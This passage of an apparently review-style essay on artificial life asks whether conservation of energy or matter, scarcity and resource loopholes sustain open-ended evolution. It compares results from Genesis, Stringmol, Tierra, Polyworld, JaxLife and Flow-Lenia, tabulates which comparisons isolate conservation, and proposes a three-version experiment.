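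Evolution remained active in 7 of 12 runs, meaning that enough genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. Without either the controller or the archive of old genomes, more than 90% of runs failed. The charge for length was therefore not enough on its own to sustain evolution, and may not have been the main reason it continued.

Sharma's stricter test requires the complexity of the agents' behaviour to keep growing. In the successful runs, complexity levelled off at 140 to 155 on her scale. She says no experiment has yet passed the test.

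She then let agents release a long-lasting chemical, to see whether changing their surroundings would restart growth in complexity. In half of the 20 runs, the program charged agents for releasing the chemical but didn't add it to the world, which separated the effect of the chemical from that of its cost. Complexity didn't grow in either group.

Later versions of Genesis encode the agents' behaviour in networks that can grow. In a run with a fixed random seed, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467, and the agents' behaviour became more varied. When Sharma capped the networks at 52 nodes, evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations and the number of species fell to 3, compared with 12 without the cap. The comparison uses only one seed, but it shows how a limit can stop growth that a designer wants.

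### Does evolution need conservation?

Plantec and colleagues cite an argument by Shkliarevsky that conservation laws are fundamental to Darwinian evolution. The reasoning is that finite matter forces organisms to compete. *Conservation of Matter Increases Evolutionary Activity* (2015) supports a weaker version of this claim with experiments in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are made of program instructions. Evolutionary activity was highest when some instructions were scarce, and it fell when the researchers supplied more of them.

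Hoverd and Stepney, in *Energy as a driver of diversity in open-ended evolution*, found a similar benefit in a world of creatures made of feet and springs. Creatures could store energy, and parents shared theirs equally with their offspring. After 200 mutations, the middle half of the population ranged in size from 280 to 2,170 units, compared with 140 to 238 in a version where nothing used energy. A larger energy supply reduced the variety, while a smaller one caused the population to die out.

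Hoverd and Stepney attribute the difference to the energy model, but their two versions also differed in who could reproduce. In the version without energy, creatures reproduced only after eating another creature. Large bodies also absorbed more energy, which helped only in the version where creatures needed it. Since they measured variety by body size, this favored the energy version.

Evolution almost certainly doesn't need conservation. The creatures in the version without energy still evolved, because a nearly fixed population made them compete. Evolution needs a limit on growth, which a population cap can provide. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists five requirements for open-ended evolution, including a practically unlimited variety of possible individuals and a continuing drive to evolve. Conservation isn't one of the five,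 though scarcity could help supply the drive.

### Costs as another specification to get wrong

One objection is that designers choose the costs by hand, just as they choose a reward. Jha and colleagues, for example, tried energy supplies from 12 to 64 units before settling on 24. With too little energy, programs starved before they could reproduce, and with too much, they had no need for social behaviour.

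*Conservation is not an ecology* reports several such side effects in Substrate, another world of self-copying programs. Copying a genome one instruction at a time took so long that having more offspring could never be an advantage, however much energy an organism had. When organisms had little spare energy, adding useless instructions killed a lineage. In a separate test where they had more, a lineage that wasted energy on a different kind of useless work declined only gradually.

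In one case, every ledger balanced, but the organisms weren't competing because the program had given each one a private food supply instead of a shared one. After the repair, eight organisms shared five packets per step, and in a 20-step test they obtained 91 packets and missed out 14 times. A ledger could balance in both versions, so the designer also has to check which organisms can take resources from others.

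This is a good argument against trusting a balanced resource budget too much, but a weak one for leaving a known leak open, because the designer also chose the resource costs in a world with a leak, including one that is zero.

### Can loopholes produce novelty?

Ray argued that freely evolving organisms would discover ways to exploit each other that no designer would think of, and the parasites that evolved in Tierra are evidence for this. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied how complexity evolves in response to parasites in a simulated chemistry. They note that parasites would cause extinction unless compartments or spatial patterns prevented it.

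Designers sometimes give agents something free on purpose. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) has agents that need energy but can program robots that use none. The robots can make land more fertile. Agents evolved to maintain diagonal strips of productive land, with robots moving along the strips and helping to raise the yield, until the system collapsed. This looks like simple farming. The study did not include a version in which robots used energy, so it is unclear whether the farming depended on robots that used no energy.

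In Polyworld, by contrast, Yaeger got only static colonies while parents gave up no energy for their offspring, and behaviour became more varied after he fixed this. A likely reason for the difference from Tierra is that a parasite takes something from its host, so hosts that resist it leave more descendants. When the program creates energy from nothing, no organism loses anything, so none gains by resisting. Designers who want arms races should therefore let agents exploit one another but remove loopholes that create resources from nothing.

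### Which comparisons isolate conservation

None of these experiments turns conservation on and off while keeping everything else the same.

| Comparison | What changed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenia and Flow-Lenia | Conservation, how matter moves and how much a cell can hold | Moving matter instead of creating it keeps patterns localised |
| Three versions of Flow-Lenia | Decay, food, random removals and newcomers | Whether these open worlds evolve more than a closed one |
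| Stringmol with different supplies | The amount of each instruction | The effect of scarcity |
| Feet and springs, with and without energy | Energy use, the birth rule and the benefit of size | The effect of a whole energy system |
| Theft at different efficiencies | The share of stolen energy that disappears | The effect of wasteful theft |
| Real and sham chemicals in Genesis | The chemical, with its cost unchanged | The effect of the chemical |

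The comparison between Lenia and Flow-Lenia, which adds conservation of mass, comes closest to testing whether enforced budgets affect how long populations keep evolving, but its measure is whether patterns stay intact. Baum and Durdanovic's economy of programs is a cleaner test because they deliberately broke the conservation of money, but they measured how well the programs solved puzzles.

A better experiment would run three versions of one world. The first would have balanced accounts. The second would add a single leak, such as 40 free units of energy for every newborn. Comparing only these two would mix the effect of the leak with the effect of having more energy. The third version would therefore have no leak but would receive the same extra energy from a declared source. At each step, the researcher could record how much energy the leak created and spread that amount evenly over the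 third world, whatever its agents did. Any difference between the second and third versions would then come from the agents' ability to trigger the gain. The researcher would also have to correct the measures of evolution for the total energy in each world, as the Flow-Lenia results show.
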